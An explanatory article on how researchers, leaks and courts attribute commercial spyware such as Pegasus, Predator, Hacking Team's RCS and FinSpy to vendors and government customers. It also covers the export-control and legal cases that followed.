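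*Government Malware Was Just Sitting on the Apple App Store for Months* (Franceschi-Bicchierai, 2026) links to two TechCrunch reports on what followed. In June 2025, Italian lawmakers on the committee that oversees the intelligence services found that the services had used spyware, with legal authorisation, against the immigration activists Casarini and Caccia. They found no evidence that the services had used Graphite against the journalist Cancellato. Paragon said that month that it had offered Italy a way to check whether anyone had used its system against Cancellato, and that Italy had declined.

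According to the other TechCrunch report, Italian prosecutors confirmed in March 2026 that someone had hacked a journalist with Paragon's spyware. This does not by itself contradict the committee, because a different operator could have carried out the attack.

For Casarini and Caccia, the evidence now connects a server fingerprint to the intelligence services. Citizen Lab supplied most of it, but the final link came from a committee that could question the agencies and consult their records.

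### Looking for infected phones in DNS caches

Server maps suggest who might be operating spyware, and DNS cache probing helps investigators locate the infected devices. To contact a domain, a phone requests the matching numerical address from a DNS server, usually run by the phone's internet provider. The server keeps the answer in a cache for a limited time in case another customer needs it.

An investigator can query a network's DNS server for a domain, with an instruction to answer only from its cache. If the answer is cached, somebody on that network has probably looked up the domain recently. For example, if answers are cached for 300 seconds and this one has 120 seconds left, the lookup happened about 180 seconds ago. If the domain belongs to a spyware server and the lookups recur for weeks, an infected phone is a likely explanation. Some DNS servers ignore the instruction and look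 up the domain anyway, so investigators have to exclude them to avoid detecting their own queries.

Citizen Lab used this method in its 2018 survey of Pegasus. Over two years of scanning, it found 1,091 addresses and 1,014 domain names that matched its fingerprints. It grouped many of them into 36 systems, each apparently run by a separate operator. It then probed DNS caches around the world for the domains and found suspected infections in 45 countries. At least ten operators appeared to have infected phones in more than one country.

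Citizen Lab listed 45 countries where phones might be infected, which need not be countries where NSO had customers. An operator can attack a phone abroad, and a target who uses a VPN may appear to be in the wrong place. NSO objected that the list was inaccurate and that the company did not operate in many of the countries on it, but this does not really answer the finding, because Citizen Lab had not presented them all as customers.

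In one case, Citizen Lab was able to check the method against a phone. Its probes suggested that an operator it linked to Saudi Arabia had infected a phone in Quebec that moved between a home internet provider and a university network. Citizen Lab matched this pattern to the movements of Omar Abdulaziz, a Saudi dissident studying there. The investigators found a text message on his phone that was disguised as a parcel notice and contained a Pegasus link. The cache data had led them to a person who had not known he was a target, which rarely happens when investigators wait for people to come forward.

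### Spyware delivered through advertisements

In October 2026, Citizen Lab and Confiant, a New York advertising security firm, published investigations that drew on online advertising market records. Al Jazeera's technical staff had noticed unusual patterns on some journalists' devices in 2024 and asked Citizen Lab to investigate, according to Digi24's *O companie israeliană specializată în tehnologia publicitară a contribuit la instalarea de* ("An Israeli ad-technology company contributed to the installation of").

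The investigation led to Discover-Tech, an Israeli firm that presents itself as an ordinary advertising business. Companies bid for advertising space on websites in automatic auctions, and bidders receive details about each visitor's device, including its internet address. The winner can also run code on the device. iTnews' *Australian gov, media networks reached by Israeli firm's spy ads* reports that Discover-Tech's advertisements contacted the company's servers as they loaded. Nothing more happened on most devices, but the servers sent selected targets code that could lead to an infection without a click.

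Al Jazeera gave Citizen Lab its network logs. According to Clubic's *Derrière cette société certifiée par Google se cachait une machine à logiciels* ("Behind this Google-certified company was a spyware machine"), the logs show a device contacting Discover-Tech's servers, then a server that assessed the device, and finally a command server. Investigators also recovered a file from a Windows computer and identified it with high confidence as a recent version of spyware from Candiru, a vendor on the US Entity List. Daily Sabah's *Israeli firm used online ads to run vast spy operation* reports that Citizen Lab used the logs to confirm that Candiru's spyware had compromised 45 Windows devices at the broadcaster in 2024 and 2025.

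Auction records show that Discover-Tech bid 3.77 billion times for advertising space between March and June 2026 and won about 442 million auctions, across 75,373 apps and 120,768 websites, iTnews reports. The winning bids led to no recorded purchases or app installations, according to Clubic, which is hard to explain if the firm was a real advertising business. Citizen Lab's investigators say in *Exposing AdFection Executive Summary* that they found no evidence of legitimate advertising activity.

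Some of the evidence against Discover-Tech's clients came from the company's own mistakes. Cadena 3's *Gobiernos utilizan anuncios online para hackear dispositivos con spyware de 'cero clic'* ("Governments use online ads to hack devices with 'zero-click' spyware") reports that the company left part of its control panel's code exposed on the login pages, so researchers could reconstruct the panel without logging in. They could also download large volumes of login records without a password. The records included logins by at least two Candiru employees and by a second vendor, Bindecy, which is direct evidence that both vendors used the platform.

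The evidence about governments is much weaker. Other logins came from addresses in Israel, Europe and the Gulf, but a login address shows only where somebody connected from, and that person could work for a vendor. Daily Sabah reports that investigators also saw devices in nine countries connect to Candiru's servers, with Belgium accounting for 56% of this activity. That figure may reflect whom operators wanted to watch in Belgium more than what the Belgian government had bought. Cadena 3 notes that it is unclear which governments were behind the attacks on Al Jazeera.

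Citizen Lab cautions that an advertisement on a network does not by itself show that anyone there was a target, although it would have given Discover-Tech information about the device that received it. For example, advertisements reached the network of Australia's nuclear science agency, which says it has found no impact on its systems. Confiant found that the advertisements it tied to Candiru were a tiny fraction of the total.

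### UltraMob and a previously unknown vendor

A small Italian digital rights group, Osservatorio Nessuno, reported finding new spyware on 30 November 2026, which it named UltraMob. The group had no infected phone to examine and drew its evidence from app files, domain names and company records.

Osservatorio Nessuno's *UltraMob* (2026) describes cloned support pages for six Italian mobile operators, which offered visitors an Android app containing the spyware. Most of the domains were on one dedicated server. One domain returned a link to an iOS Shortcut, a small automated routine for iPhones. The researchers decoded the Shortcut and found the identifier of an app called MySupport, which was still on Apple's App Store when they searched for it. MySupport looked like a tool for testing mobile coverage and did nothing hostile until the user ran the Shortcut and entered a code. The researchers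 decrypted a copy of the app and found the address of its command server, which was under one of the domains they already had.

The same dedicated server also hosted test systems under the domain of a company, Robco SpA. This is good evidence of a link to Robco, because only somebody who controls a domain can create addresses under it, and unrelated businesses do not normally share a dedicated server. According to Freedom Bunker's *Apple Approved A Spy App That Stopped Recording The Moment You Unlocked* (2026), the Android and iPhone versions also used the same command servers and storage.

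A firm called MKV Srls, which no longer existed, had published MySupport. According to company records, it shared an administrator and a Sicilian address with Robco and with Makrovision, an established surveillance vendor. The shared ownership agrees with the evidence from the server, though alone it would not prove that Robco had made the spyware.

Franceschi-Bicchierai reports that Donncha Ó Cearbhaill of Amnesty and Kristina Balaam of Citizen Lab analysed both versions of the spyware and confirmed the findings. Ó Cearbhaill also observed that there is no very clear line between the data collected by spyware and by some legitimate but intrusive apps, so a list of permissions would not have been enough to show that MySupport was spyware. The case against it depends on its hidden activation and on how it concealed its recording, which stopped whenever the user unlocked the phone.

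Osservatorio Nessuno found no victims and did not identify a customer. Franceschi-Bicchierai writes that the vendor appears to sell to Italian government customers. The company records support this: according to Dnews' *Κατασκοπευτικό λογισμικό παρέμεινε για έξι μήνες στο App Store της Apple* ("Spyware remained on Apple's App Store for six months"), they describe Robco's business as interception systems for investigative and judicial use. An Italian public body is therefore a likely buyer, but this evidence doesn't show which one. The Italian companies did not respond to requests for comment.

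### Vendor, country and agency

A country named in these investigations may be where a server is located, where an infected device was, or whose government was operating the spyware. Readers need to check which is meant, because these are often different countries and only the last meaning makes a government responsible. The grades below are judgements about the cases described here and assume that the technical work is sound.

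| Evidence | Vendor | Operator's country | Agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certificates and pages on servers | Strong when several clues agree, as with Paragon | Weak for rented servers; moderate for local telecoms lines | None |
| Address registrations | None | Moderate to strong | Weak to moderate, as in Ontario |
| DNS cache probing | Depends on the fingerprint | Weak; it locates infected devices | None |
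| File from an infected computer | Strong | None | None |
| Advertising auction records | Weak | None | None |
| Exposed login records | Strong for vendors whose staff logged in | Weak | None |
| App files, domains and company records | Strong for Robco | Moderate | None |
| Official findings based on agency records | Strong | Strong | Strong, if the inquiry was thorough |

Outsiders can sometimes name an agency without official help, but usually only because the operator was careless, as with the Serbian agency's address in NoviSpy's settings. If an operator rented its servers through an intermediary and registered nothing in its own name, investigators could identify only the vendor and, at best, the country.

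## Leaked company records, from Hacking Team to Intellexa

Outside investigators can usually only guess which agencies buy a vendor's spyware, but the vendor's invoices list them. Such records seldom become public, but on 5 July 2015 a hacker released more than 400 gigabytes of files from Hacking Team. The company, based in Milan with about 40 employees, sold spyware called Remote Control System to police forces and intelligence services.

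The leak became public when someone hijacked Hacking Team's Twitter account, posted screenshots of employees' emails and then linked to a torrent of the company's files, SecurityWeek reported. EDRi's *Surveillance technology company Hacking Team hacked* (2015) adds that the intruder renamed the account "Hacked Team". Mail folders made up 189 gigabytes of the material, according to Have I Been Pwned's *Hacking Team Data Breach*, and WikiLeaks put the emails in a searchable archive. The rest included client lists with maintenance dates, invoices, source code and passwords, according to Engadget's *How spyware peddler Hacking Team was publicly dismantled* (2015). A hacker using the name Phineas Fisher claimed responsibility, but nobody has publicly established who that is.

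### Testing whether the files were genuine

A Hacking Team employee at first claimed that the archive contained a virus and false information. Ten days after the breach, EDRi wrote that nobody had independently verified the documents, although few experts doubted them because there were so many and their contents were plausible. The archive's size is good evidence that most of it is real, but weaker evidence that any one document is, because a forger could hide a false invoice among thousands of real ones.

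The source code was the easiest part of the leak to test, because it included working attacks on flaws that software makers did not know about, one of them in Adobe's Flash Player. *Little sympathy for breached Hacking Team* (Virus Bulletin, 2015) reports that Adobe promised a fix within days and that criminals had already added the attack to at least three exploit kits, or packages of ready-made attacks. Few forgers would have such an attack and be willing to give it away. The company in effect accepted that the code was its own on 8 July, when its spokesman, Eric Rabe, warned that "terrorists, extortionists and others" could now use its technology (republished in Dissent, *Hacking Team claims terrorists can now use its tools*, 2015).

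The best way to check a leaked email or letter is to compare it with a copy held outside the company. The leak contains an August 2014 exchange between Rabe and Barton Gellman, who was covering the spyware industry for the Washington Post. Gellman could compare the leaked version with his own, and the Century Foundation, where he also worked, later wrote about the exchange. United Nations investigators could also check the leaked letters against the ones they had sent. Motherboard reported that its sources considered the files legitimate, and one source separately confirmed that Sudan had been a customer.

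By 22 July, Hacking Team was arguing that it had sold "strictly within the law and regulation as it applied at the time", according to Dennis Fisher (2015), in *The Hacking Team says it "has always sold strictly within the law"*. If the leaked invoices had been forged, the company would more naturally have said so.

### The Sudan file

Seventeen months before the breach, Citizen Lab's *Mapping Hacking Team's "Untraceable" Spyware* (2014) had named 21 governments, including Sudan, as suspected users of the spyware. Scans had detected a server in Sudan between December 2012 and January 2014, in a block of eight addresses labelled "Mesbar", an Arabic word for a device used to probe. Hacking Team refused to name its clients but said it did not sell to blacklisted or repressive governments.

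Privacy International, a British campaign group, took the finding to the UN Panel of Experts that monitors sanctions on Sudan. The panel asked Hacking Team in June 2014 whether it had sold to Sudan, according to Privacy International's *Eight things we know so far from the Hacking Team hack* and The Intercept (2015), though Motherboard dates the inquiry to September. Hacking Team did not answer the letter for months. On 24 November it cut off Sudan's service. Giancarlo Russo, its chief operating officer, described the account that month as "unofficially suspended, on-hold" and explained that the company was discussing export limits with an Italian ministry.

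The company finally replied in January 2015, after the Italian authorities had prodded it, and told the panel that it was not currently selling to Sudan. That may have been true, since the service had stopped in November and a leaked list gives 31 December 2014 as the end of the subscription. But the panel also wanted to know about earlier sales. Hacking Team responded that its software was not a weapon, that the panel therefore had no authority over it, and that past sales were confidential. A lawyer advising the company argued that someone who sold sandwiches to Sudan would break no law, and that "HT should be treated like a sandwich vendor". The panel answered, in a letter that Techdirt's *Hacking Team Hacked* quotes, that the software was "ideally suited" to military electronic intelligence and might count as military equipment.

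The panel asked five times whether the company had ever done business with Sudan. Its last letter set a deadline of 30 June 2015, and the hacker published the files five days after the deadline. ITPro's *Hacking Team data leak 'reveals links to Sudan and Russia'* reports that they included an invoice dated 5 September 2012, which cites a €960,000 contract signed on 29 June. Motherboard found that Sudan's National Intelligence and Security Service had paid in two transfers of €480,000, the second in September 2012. Citizen Lab's scans first detected the Sudanese server about three months later.

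The emails also show that the executives wanted to stay out of the panel's reports. "We absolutely need to avoid being mentioned in these documents," Russo wrote.

In *Final report of the Panel of Experts on the Sudan*, Srivastav, Gunaratne and colleagues (2016) identified Hacking Team's sale to Sudan and concluded that the software could be classed as military equipment. They also found, with more than 99% confidence, that the company had "certainly obstructed" their work and so had failed to comply with a Security Council resolution. That finding concerns the company's conduct towards the panel. Whether the sale broke the embargo is a harder question. Privacy International points out that EU states generally took the embargo to cover goods on their common military list, which did not include this software. An analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations left the question for others to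 decide.

### Checking the 2014 map against the client list

The leak also let anyone check the map Citizen Lab had drawn. Remote Control System sent stolen data through a chain of rented servers in several countries to an endpoint, which Citizen Lab took to be the government's own server. Servers in the same chain often returned identical certificates, so Citizen Lab could group them when drawing the map.

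To find the endpoint, Citizen Lab relied on the fact that older operating systems give sequential numbers to the packets of data they send. It waited until a suspected endpoint was idle and noted its latest packet number. It then sent a request to one of the rented servers and checked the endpoint's number again. If the number had risen by more than the check itself would cause, the endpoint had handled the request. Citizen Lab repeated the test more than ten times for each pair of server and endpoint. In one case, servers in Hong Kong, the Netherlands, Britain and the United States all led to one machine in Mexico.

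All 21 countries in Citizen Lab's report appear on the leaked client list, and each had at least one customer who first bought the product by the end of 2013. Citizen Lab (2015) and Privacy International both reported this match. Citizen Lab was checking its own work, but the list is public and the comparison is easy to repeat. The match is weaker evidence that the leak is authentic, because a forger could have copied the countries from Citizen Lab's report.

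The map was much more accurate than complete. The client list has 72 entries in 41 countries, and Privacy International counted at least 45 countries as buyers. Ten of the 41 first bought in 2014 or 2015, too late for a map published in February 2014. Of the other 31, Citizen Lab missed ten: Bahrain, Cyprus, the Czech Republic, Ecuador, Luxembourg, Mongolia, Russia, Singapore, Spain and the United States. OCCRP's *Online Surveillance Firm 'Hacking Team' Gets Hacked* also names customers, including the FBI, in five of the countries Citizen Lab missed.

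| Comparison | Calculation | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Countries Citizen Lab named that were customers | 21 ÷ 21 | 100% |
| Customer countries found, using Privacy International's minimum | 21 ÷ 45 | 47% at most |
| Customer countries found, using the client list | 21 ÷ 41 | 51% |
| Same, only countries with a first sale by the end of 2013 | 21 ÷ 31 | 68% |
| Same, without the three countries identified from attacks | 18 ÷ 31 | 58% |

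The fourth row is the fairest test of the map as a whole, though it may still be slightly harsh, since a customer that signed a contract late in 2013 might not have had a working server before the scans ended. The last row is a better test of scanning alone, because Citizen Lab stated in its footnotes that it had named Ethiopia, Oman and the United Arab Emirates based on who was targeted or on a file found in the country.

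These figures count countries, but the customers were agencies. By the end of 2013 the list had 53 entries, a few with no recorded revenue, and 39 of the 53 were in countries that Citizen Lab had named. Citizen Lab found 74% of the customers if naming a country counts as finding every customer there, and 40% if it counts as finding only one. Neither percentage measures error, because Citizen Lab did not claim to have identified the agencies.

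Mexico had six entries by then, including several state governments and the national oil company. Citizen Lab had listed five Mexican addresses, but these may not have belonged to five customers, since an operator's address can change, as it did in Poland. Nigeria's only entry is the government of Bayelsa State, so a reader who inferred from the map that the federal government was a customer would have been wrong.

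Colombia is harder to score. The country's police appear on the client list, but Privacy International reports that the US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) was running Hacking Team's product from the American embassy in Bogotá. The single Colombian address on the map could have belonged to either agency. If it belonged to the DEA, Citizen Lab attributed an American customer to Colombia, but its answer would still count as correct because Colombia's police are on the list.

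### FinFisher and Intellexa

Phineas Fisher had already broken into Gamma, the company behind a rival spyware product called FinFisher, in August 2014. That leak was about a tenth the size of the later one and contained price lists, software and customer support records, but no comparable archive of executives' emails. The support records were the most revealing part, because a customer in Bahrain had asked Gamma for help and sent details of the computers it was monitoring. The activist group Bahrain Watch recognised lawyers and opposition figures among the targets. Gamma had earlier suggested that someone might have stolen a demonstration copy of its software. A later German prosecution of former FinFisher managers concerned Turkey rather than Bahrain.

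Spyware companies also read leaks about their competitors, and Engadget notes that Hacking Team's servers held leaked FinFisher files. When researchers first linked FinFisher to Bahrain in 2012, a Hacking Team account manager sent colleagues the news with a smiley face and the words "there's an opportunity in Bahrain". Bahrain's defence ministry bought Hacking Team's product the following year, according to The Intercept.

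Inside Story, Haaretz and WAV Research Collective obtained internal documents, marketing material and training videos leaked from Intellexa, which sells Predator, and worked on them for months. Amnesty International's Security Lab examined a selection and published its analysis as *To Catch a Predator* in December 2025. The most important item is a recording of a mid-2023 training session for support staff, in which an instructor connects to a customer's Predator system using TeamViewer, an ordinary commercial program for controlling a computer remotely. When a colleague asks whether this is a test system, the instructor answers that it is a live "customer environment".

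The TeamViewer window listed at least ten apparent customers by codename. The instructor chose one called Eagle and spent half an hour browsing its logs. The logs recorded a failed attempt to infect a phone in Kazakhstan, including the infection link, the target's IP address and the software versions on the phone. They also contained two domains that imitated Kazakh news sites, which Amnesty had already identified through its own scans as Predator domains. Amnesty concluded that Eagle was Kazakhstan.

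Vendors usually claim that they cannot see what their customers do. NSO Group told the EU's data protection supervisor in 2023 that it "does not operate Pegasus and is not privy to the data collected". That claim is harder to defend in court if a vendor can enter a customer's system. Intellexa's video shows the login page for the customer's control panel with the username already filled in, so somebody had probably signed in from that computer before. Amnesty infers that staff could reach the targets' messages and photos. That inference is reasonable given the network they were on, although the excerpts Amnesty describes don't show staff reading anyone's messages. Amnesty also cautions that the video doesn't establish such access for every customer or at all times.

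Haaretz asked Intellexa whether it had access to customer systems. A lawyer for its founder, Tal Dilian, did not address access but replied that Dilian had "not committed any crime nor operated any cyber system in Greece or anywhere else".

Amnesty was highly confident that the files were genuine, mainly because they matched technical evidence about Predator that it had never published. Such a match is stronger evidence than a match with public reports, which a forger could have copied. One internal document from 2020 lists file names and settings that also appear in Predator samples Citizen Lab obtained while investigating attacks on Egyptians in 2021. If the document is real, this match ties those attacks to Intellexa. But it is weaker evidence that the document is real, because researchers had published those names before the leak.

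The Intellexa files allow only a rough version of the Hacking Team test. Business records show that the company bought seven TeamViewer licences in June 2021, and Amnesty's scans found seven likely active customers around September of that year. The numbers match, but this doesn't establish whether the seven customers were the same or whether Intellexa bought one licence for each.

### What only internal records show

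Hacking Team's leaked records show what its managers knew about Ethiopia, which examining a phone could not have revealed. In early 2014, Citizen Lab reported finding the company's spyware on the computers of Ethiopian journalists living near Washington. It reported another attack in March 2015. A Hacking Team developer told colleagues that the researchers had traced this attack because "these geniuses", meaning the customer, had reused an email address. The chief executive, David Vincenzetti, ordered a temporary suspension, and the company asked the Ethiopian agency for an explanation. The agency replied that the target was "one of the top leaders of a terrorist organization, not a journalist". The operations chief favoured closing the account but added, "I know that 700k is a relevant sum." The Intercept reports that within weeks the company was offering Ethiopia a new contract with more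 training and supervision.

These emails show both the customer's justification and the vendor's motive. As Citizen Lab noted after the leak, they also show that the company's engineers sometimes confirmed Citizen Lab's findings privately while the company questioned them in public.

The same archive contains a rare inside account of how an export control affected a company. In autumn 2014 the Italian government froze all of Hacking Team's exports because of "possible uses concerning internal repression and violations of human rights". Vincenzetti calculated that the company had about two million euros and was spending 500,000 a month, so the freeze could have put it out of business by the spring. He lobbied through the company's Italian customers, including the Carabinieri and the prime minister's office, and the ministry lifted the freeze in November. The company then negotiated a general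 licence for exports to Wassenaar countries. Privacy International's *Hacking Team's Global License Revoked by Italian Export Authorities* reports that Italy withdrew this licence in 2016. Privacy International had asked for a freeze in March 2014, and it learned from the leaked emails how much the company had feared the one that followed.

Leaks also expose sales with no known victims. Amnesty knew of no one in Kazakhstan who had been targeted with Predator, although it had documented Pegasus on the phones of four young activists there in 2021. Investigators who relied on examining targets' phones would have had nothing to report about the Kazakh customer.

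### Theft, harm and age

Investigators cannot control when a leak happens. The Hacking Team files appeared almost three years after Sudan's second payment and more than seven months after the company had cut off the service. If the files had leaked in 2013, the panel could have acted while an intelligence service was still using the product. Without the leak, the panel would have had only a server address and a vendor that refused to answer.

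The hacker also broke the law and hurt people who had nothing to do with the company's sales. Criminals took an attack on Flash from the files, exposing anyone who used the software, at least until Adobe's fix reached them. The archive included security tests that Hacking Team had carried out for banks, and the correspondence of everyone who had written to the company. De Tomas Colatin's *The Hacking Team Hack (2015)* reports that Phineas Fisher called the attack ethical hacking in a guide published afterwards, and notes that the attack made the surveillance tools available to everybody. The company asked all its customers to stop using the product, which also affected police forces with lawful cases.

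The Intellexa partners avoided much of this harm by publishing only selected screenshots and reproductions. Outsiders therefore have to trust the partners' selection, whereas anyone can search Hacking Team's email for a message that contradicts an accusation. Full publication also makes tampering easier to detect, since a false invoice ought to conflict with bank records, emails or support requests elsewhere in the archive. Tampering is still possible, so a reader who relies on one document should look for other records of the same sale.

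Even authentic records go out of date. Intellexa's training video was more than two years old when Amnesty described it, and Amnesty could not tell whether all the systems on the screen were still active when the company recorded it. *Intellexa's Global Corporate Web* (Vögele, 2025) reported that the group was still active in several countries, including Iraq, after changing its servers and methods. *Angola* (Amnesty International, 2026) reported that Predator had been used to hack a prominent journalist in that country. In summer 2025, a human rights lawyer from Balochistan, in Pakistan, received a WhatsApp message from an unknown number with a link that Amnesty attributed to Predator. That link, sent two years after the video was recorded, was the first reported evidence of the spyware in Pakistan.

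## Showing that a rule was broken, and what followed

Most forensic evidence concerns how commercial spyware is used, but most laws on it govern its sale. A customer can therefore abuse spyware that the vendor exported legally. Israel's defence ministry licenses NSO Group's exports, so Israel probably approved the sales behind most Pegasus infections. Greece licensed Intellexa in 2021 to export Predator to Madagascar, as its foreign ministry admitted a year later. Finding Predator on a Malagasy journalist's phone would be grounds for asking why Greece approved the sale, but not evidence of an unlicensed export.

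A prosecutor who alleges an unlicensed export has to prove who exported the software, when, where it went and that no licence covered it. The date matters because a vendor that exported before the control took effect broke no rule. Four German organisations assembled evidence on every point against FinFisher, the Munich company behind the spyware FinSpy, without seeing the company's or the government's files.

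### The complaint against FinFisher

In June and July 2017, supporters of the Turkish opposition held a three-week "March for Justice". An unknown operator set up a website that imitated the march's own and promoted it through fake Twitter accounts. The site offered an Android app that was supposed to help supporters organise. Once installed, the app hid its icon and gave the operator access to calls, messages, location and the microphone. In May 2018, Access Now identified the app as FinSpy, and the Berlin security firm Cure53 checked its analysis.

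On 5 July 2019, the Society for Civil Liberties (GFF), the European Center for Constitutional and Human Rights (ECCHR), Reporters Without Borders Germany and the news site netzpolitik.org filed a criminal complaint with Munich prosecutors. Buermeyer, Saage-Maaß and colleagues (2019), in *Criminal complaint*, accused managers at FinFisher and two related companies of exporting FinSpy to Turkey without a licence.

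To identify the exporter, the complainants compared the app with a FinSpy sample from the 2014 leak. Some functions, including the one for monitoring phone calls, were identical word for word, and a code comment contained the text "FIN_GIFT". The fragments in circulation were not enough to build a working copy, so the complainants argued that only the manufacturer could have produced the new version. They also had to show that the software was exported from Germany, because the group had once sold from Britain. Its British company had told a UK government complaints body that it stopped exporting the software in April 2012.

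An EU licence requirement for intrusion software took effect on 1 January 2015, and a separate German one followed on 18 July. The app contained a Google component no older than 23 September 2016, and its digital signature was dated 10 October 2016. A developer can falsify such dates, but the complainants pointed out that doing so would bring no advantage and would make later versions harder to manage. Even if Turkey had bought FinSpy before 2015, FinFisher would have needed a licence for this version, because the German rule also covers maintenance and has no exception for old contracts.

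The evidence about the destination was weaker. The website was in Turkish, and its internet address hosted only Turkish sites. Microsoft had also reported FinSpy attacks in the first half of 2016, with 84% of the affected users in Turkey. This shows where the targets were but not that the Turkish government was the customer, although it is hard to think of another government with as much interest in the Turkish opposition.

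German export licences are confidential, but members of parliament had asked the government about them. On 19 June 2019 a state secretary confirmed that Germany had not licensed any exports of intrusion software since January 2015, so the complainants did not need to read any licence. If there had been even one for a FinFisher customer outside the EU, they would have had to find out whether it covered this export.

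### What the prosecutors added

The prosecutors had opened an investigation by September 2019, according to ECCHR's *German prosecutor opens criminal investigation into FinFisher for selling spyware to Turkey* (2019). In October 2020 investigators searched 15 business premises and homes in Munich and Romania over three days. They also cooperated with Sweden, Cyprus, Malaysia and Bulgaria, according to Duane Morris' *Germany* (2023). On 3 May 2023 the prosecutors charged four former managing directors, whom they did not name.

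The prosecutors' account, which WorldECR's *Four indicted in Germany for violating export controls on surveillance software* (2023) quotes at length, is much more detailed than the complaint. They say FinFisher's managers signed a €5.04 million contract with Turkey at the end of January 2015, a few weeks after the licence requirement took effect. The contract listed a Bulgarian company as the seller and a "General Directorate for Customs Control" in Ankara as the recipient, but no such directorate existed. According to the prosecutors, the real recipient was Turkey's intelligence service, MIT, and the managers in Munich controlled the deal throughout.

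If the prosecutors are correct, the complainants had identified the right company and the right country, but had dated the export at least 20 months after the contract and knew nothing of the Bulgarian seller. Not knowing about the seller could have defeated their case, because the German government's answer to parliament covered only German licences, and an exporter based in Bulgaria would have applied to the Bulgarian authorities. The prosecutors allege that the managers used the Bulgarian company to export without a licence, which nobody could have tested from the app. GFF's *Illegal Spyware Exports* names such cross-border company structures as a main reason prosecutions of this kind have been rare.

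FinFisher denied the accusations, and its distributor, Elaman, said it had never sold the software in Turkey. FinFisher also won a preliminary injunction against one of the complainants' own news reports about the case. The Berlin court considered the accusations unprovable and the reporting one-sided, although prosecutors found the same evidence strong enough to start an investigation.

The prosecutors then seized the companies' accounts, and in March 2022 FinFisher and two partner companies filed for insolvency. The business closed before any court had ruled on whether its managers had committed a crime. After charges are filed in Germany, a court must decide whether to open a trial, and neither GFF nor ECCHR reports that one has begun. Netzpolitik.org's *Staatstrojaner in Angola* ("State Trojan in Angola"), published in 2026, nine years after the app appeared on the fake website, also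 reports nothing after the charges.

### Blue Coat in Syria and Hacking Team in Italy

Investigators have much less to prove when an embargo is broad. In 2011 the United States required a licence for almost every export to Syria apart from food and medicine, so an American surveillance device in Damascus was itself strong evidence that somebody had broken the rules. That October the activist group Telecomix published logs from Blue Coat Systems devices that were filtering Syrian web traffic. The devices worked on the network and did not infect phones, so they were not spyware, but they raised a similar export question. Blue Coat, a Californian company, first denied selling to Syria and then acknowledged that at least 13 of its devices were there. It said it had shipped them to a distributor in Dubai, believing that they were for an Iraqi ministry.

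The US Commerce Department investigated the sales and concluded that the distributor, Computerlinks FZCO, had given Blue Coat false information about the buyers. In April 2013 the distributor agreed to pay a civil penalty of $2.8 million. Telecomix had established where the devices were, but it couldn't have learned from its logs that the distributor had misled the manufacturer.

Italy withdrew Hacking Team's general export licence on 31 March 2016 without having to prove a breach, because the ministry that grants a licence can reconsider it. The decision came almost nine months after the company's files were leaked, and two months after the murder of Giulio Regeni, an Italian researcher, had damaged Italy's relations with Egypt, where he was killed and whose government was a Hacking Team customer. The leak may therefore have been only part of the reason. The company could still sell within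 the EU and apply for individual licences to sell elsewhere.

### Penalties that do not depend on an export licence

When the Commerce Department put NSO Group on the Entity List in November 2021, it also did not need to prove an illegal export. It can list a foreign company if it has reasonable cause to believe that the company has acted against American national security or foreign policy interests. The department said that governments had used NSO's and Candiru's tools against officials, journalists and activists, and phone examinations can establish such use.

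WhatsApp discovered in May 2019 that Pegasus operators were attacking phones through its servers. That October it sued NSO over attacks on about 1,400 devices, relying on American computer crime law and WhatsApp's terms of service. NSO claimed the immunity of the governments it worked for, a dispute that ended only when the Supreme Court declined to hear it in January 2023. In December 2024 Judge Phyllis Hamilton ruled that NSO was liable. The company had to answer questions under oath and produce documents, though she penalised it for failing to hand over the Pegasus source code properly. WhatsApp used the testimony to argue that a customer only entered a phone number and NSO's system did the rest.

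In May 2025 a jury ordered NSO to pay WhatsApp about $445,000 in compensation and $167 million in punitive damages. In October the judge found the punitive award excessive and reduced it to nine times the compensation, or about $4 million. She also ordered NSO to stop attacking WhatsApp and its users, and NSO appealed. The injunction may matter more to NSO than the reduced award because it bars the company's spyware from one of the most useful routes into a phone, but it does not cover attacks through other apps.

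The Greek trial was about the attacks themselves, so evidence from phones was directly relevant. Citizen Lab published the first signs of Predator in Greece in late 2021 and later confirmed infections on the phones of Thanasis Koukakis, a financial journalist, and Artemis Seaford, a former Meta manager, according to The Citizen Lab's *Intellexa Founder, Three Others Sentenced to 8 Years in Prison* (2026). On 26 February 2026 an Athens court convicted Intellexa's founder, Tal Dilian, along with Sara Hamou, Felix Bitzios and Giannis Lavranos, of unlawful access to information systems, violation of communications privacy and interference with personal data systems. All four deny the charges, according to The Straits Times' *Greek court finds four guilty of prying on private data*.

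The court sentenced each of them to 126 years and eight months. EDRi's *Predatorgate* explains this total as the sum of the penalties for the individual targets. Each could serve at most eight years, because the offences were misdemeanours. The court suspended the sentences pending appeal, and a hearing is scheduled for 11 December 2026. The judges also sent the file back to prosecutors to consider more serious offences, but the Supreme Court has since declined to reopen the part concerning espionage, according to Dnews' *Intellexa Founder Faces Fresh Legal Challenge in Germany Over Predator Spyware*.

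Nobody has been convicted of ordering the surveillance. Supreme Court prosecutors cleared state agencies and officials in 2024, despite what Human Rights Watch's *Greek Court Finds Spyware Executives Guilty* (2026) describes as documented evidence of their involvement. The head of the intelligence service and the prime minister's chief of staff lost their jobs over the scandal. In legal terms, Greece has held people on the vendor's side responsible for the attacks without establishing who operated the spyware.

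A new complaint in Germany concerns only an attempted infection. Trung Khoa Lê, a journalist, received a link to Predator on X in 2023, and Amnesty's experts concluded that clicking it would probably have infected his phone. He and GFF have asked the Berlin authorities to find out who was behind the attempt.

### Whether exposure changed what vendors and customers do

The US government had already acted against Intellexa when an operator used Predator in Angola. The Treasury followed the 2023 Entity List entries with sanctions on Dilian and Hamou in March 2024, which froze any American assets and barred Americans from dealing with them. Amnesty dated the infection of the Angolan journalist Teixeira Cândido's phone to May 2024. The sale may have predated the US measures. The Portuguese weekly Expresso, which *Staatstrojaner in Angola* cites, reported on a leaked Intellexa document from April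 2021 that named a former FinFisher managing director as responsible for Intellexa's business in Angola. If the document is accurate, he was working for another spyware vendor within months of the Munich searches. He did not answer netzpolitik.org's questions.

Around the new year of 2026, the Treasury took three people off its Intellexa sanctions list, including Hamou but not Dilian. An American official told Reuters that the three had shown they were separating themselves from the group. About eight weeks later, the Greek court convicted Hamou. Citizen Lab has also reported that between 2020 and 2026 a company linked to her was a shareholder of Discover-Tech, the Israeli firm that delivered spyware through advertisements. Discover-Tech's clients included Candiru, which infected computers at Al Jazeera three years after being listed by the United States.

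Pegasus customers also kept using the spyware. The infections of the Serbian student's iPhone came two to three months after the WhatsApp injunction. They did not violate it, because the attacker used iMessage.

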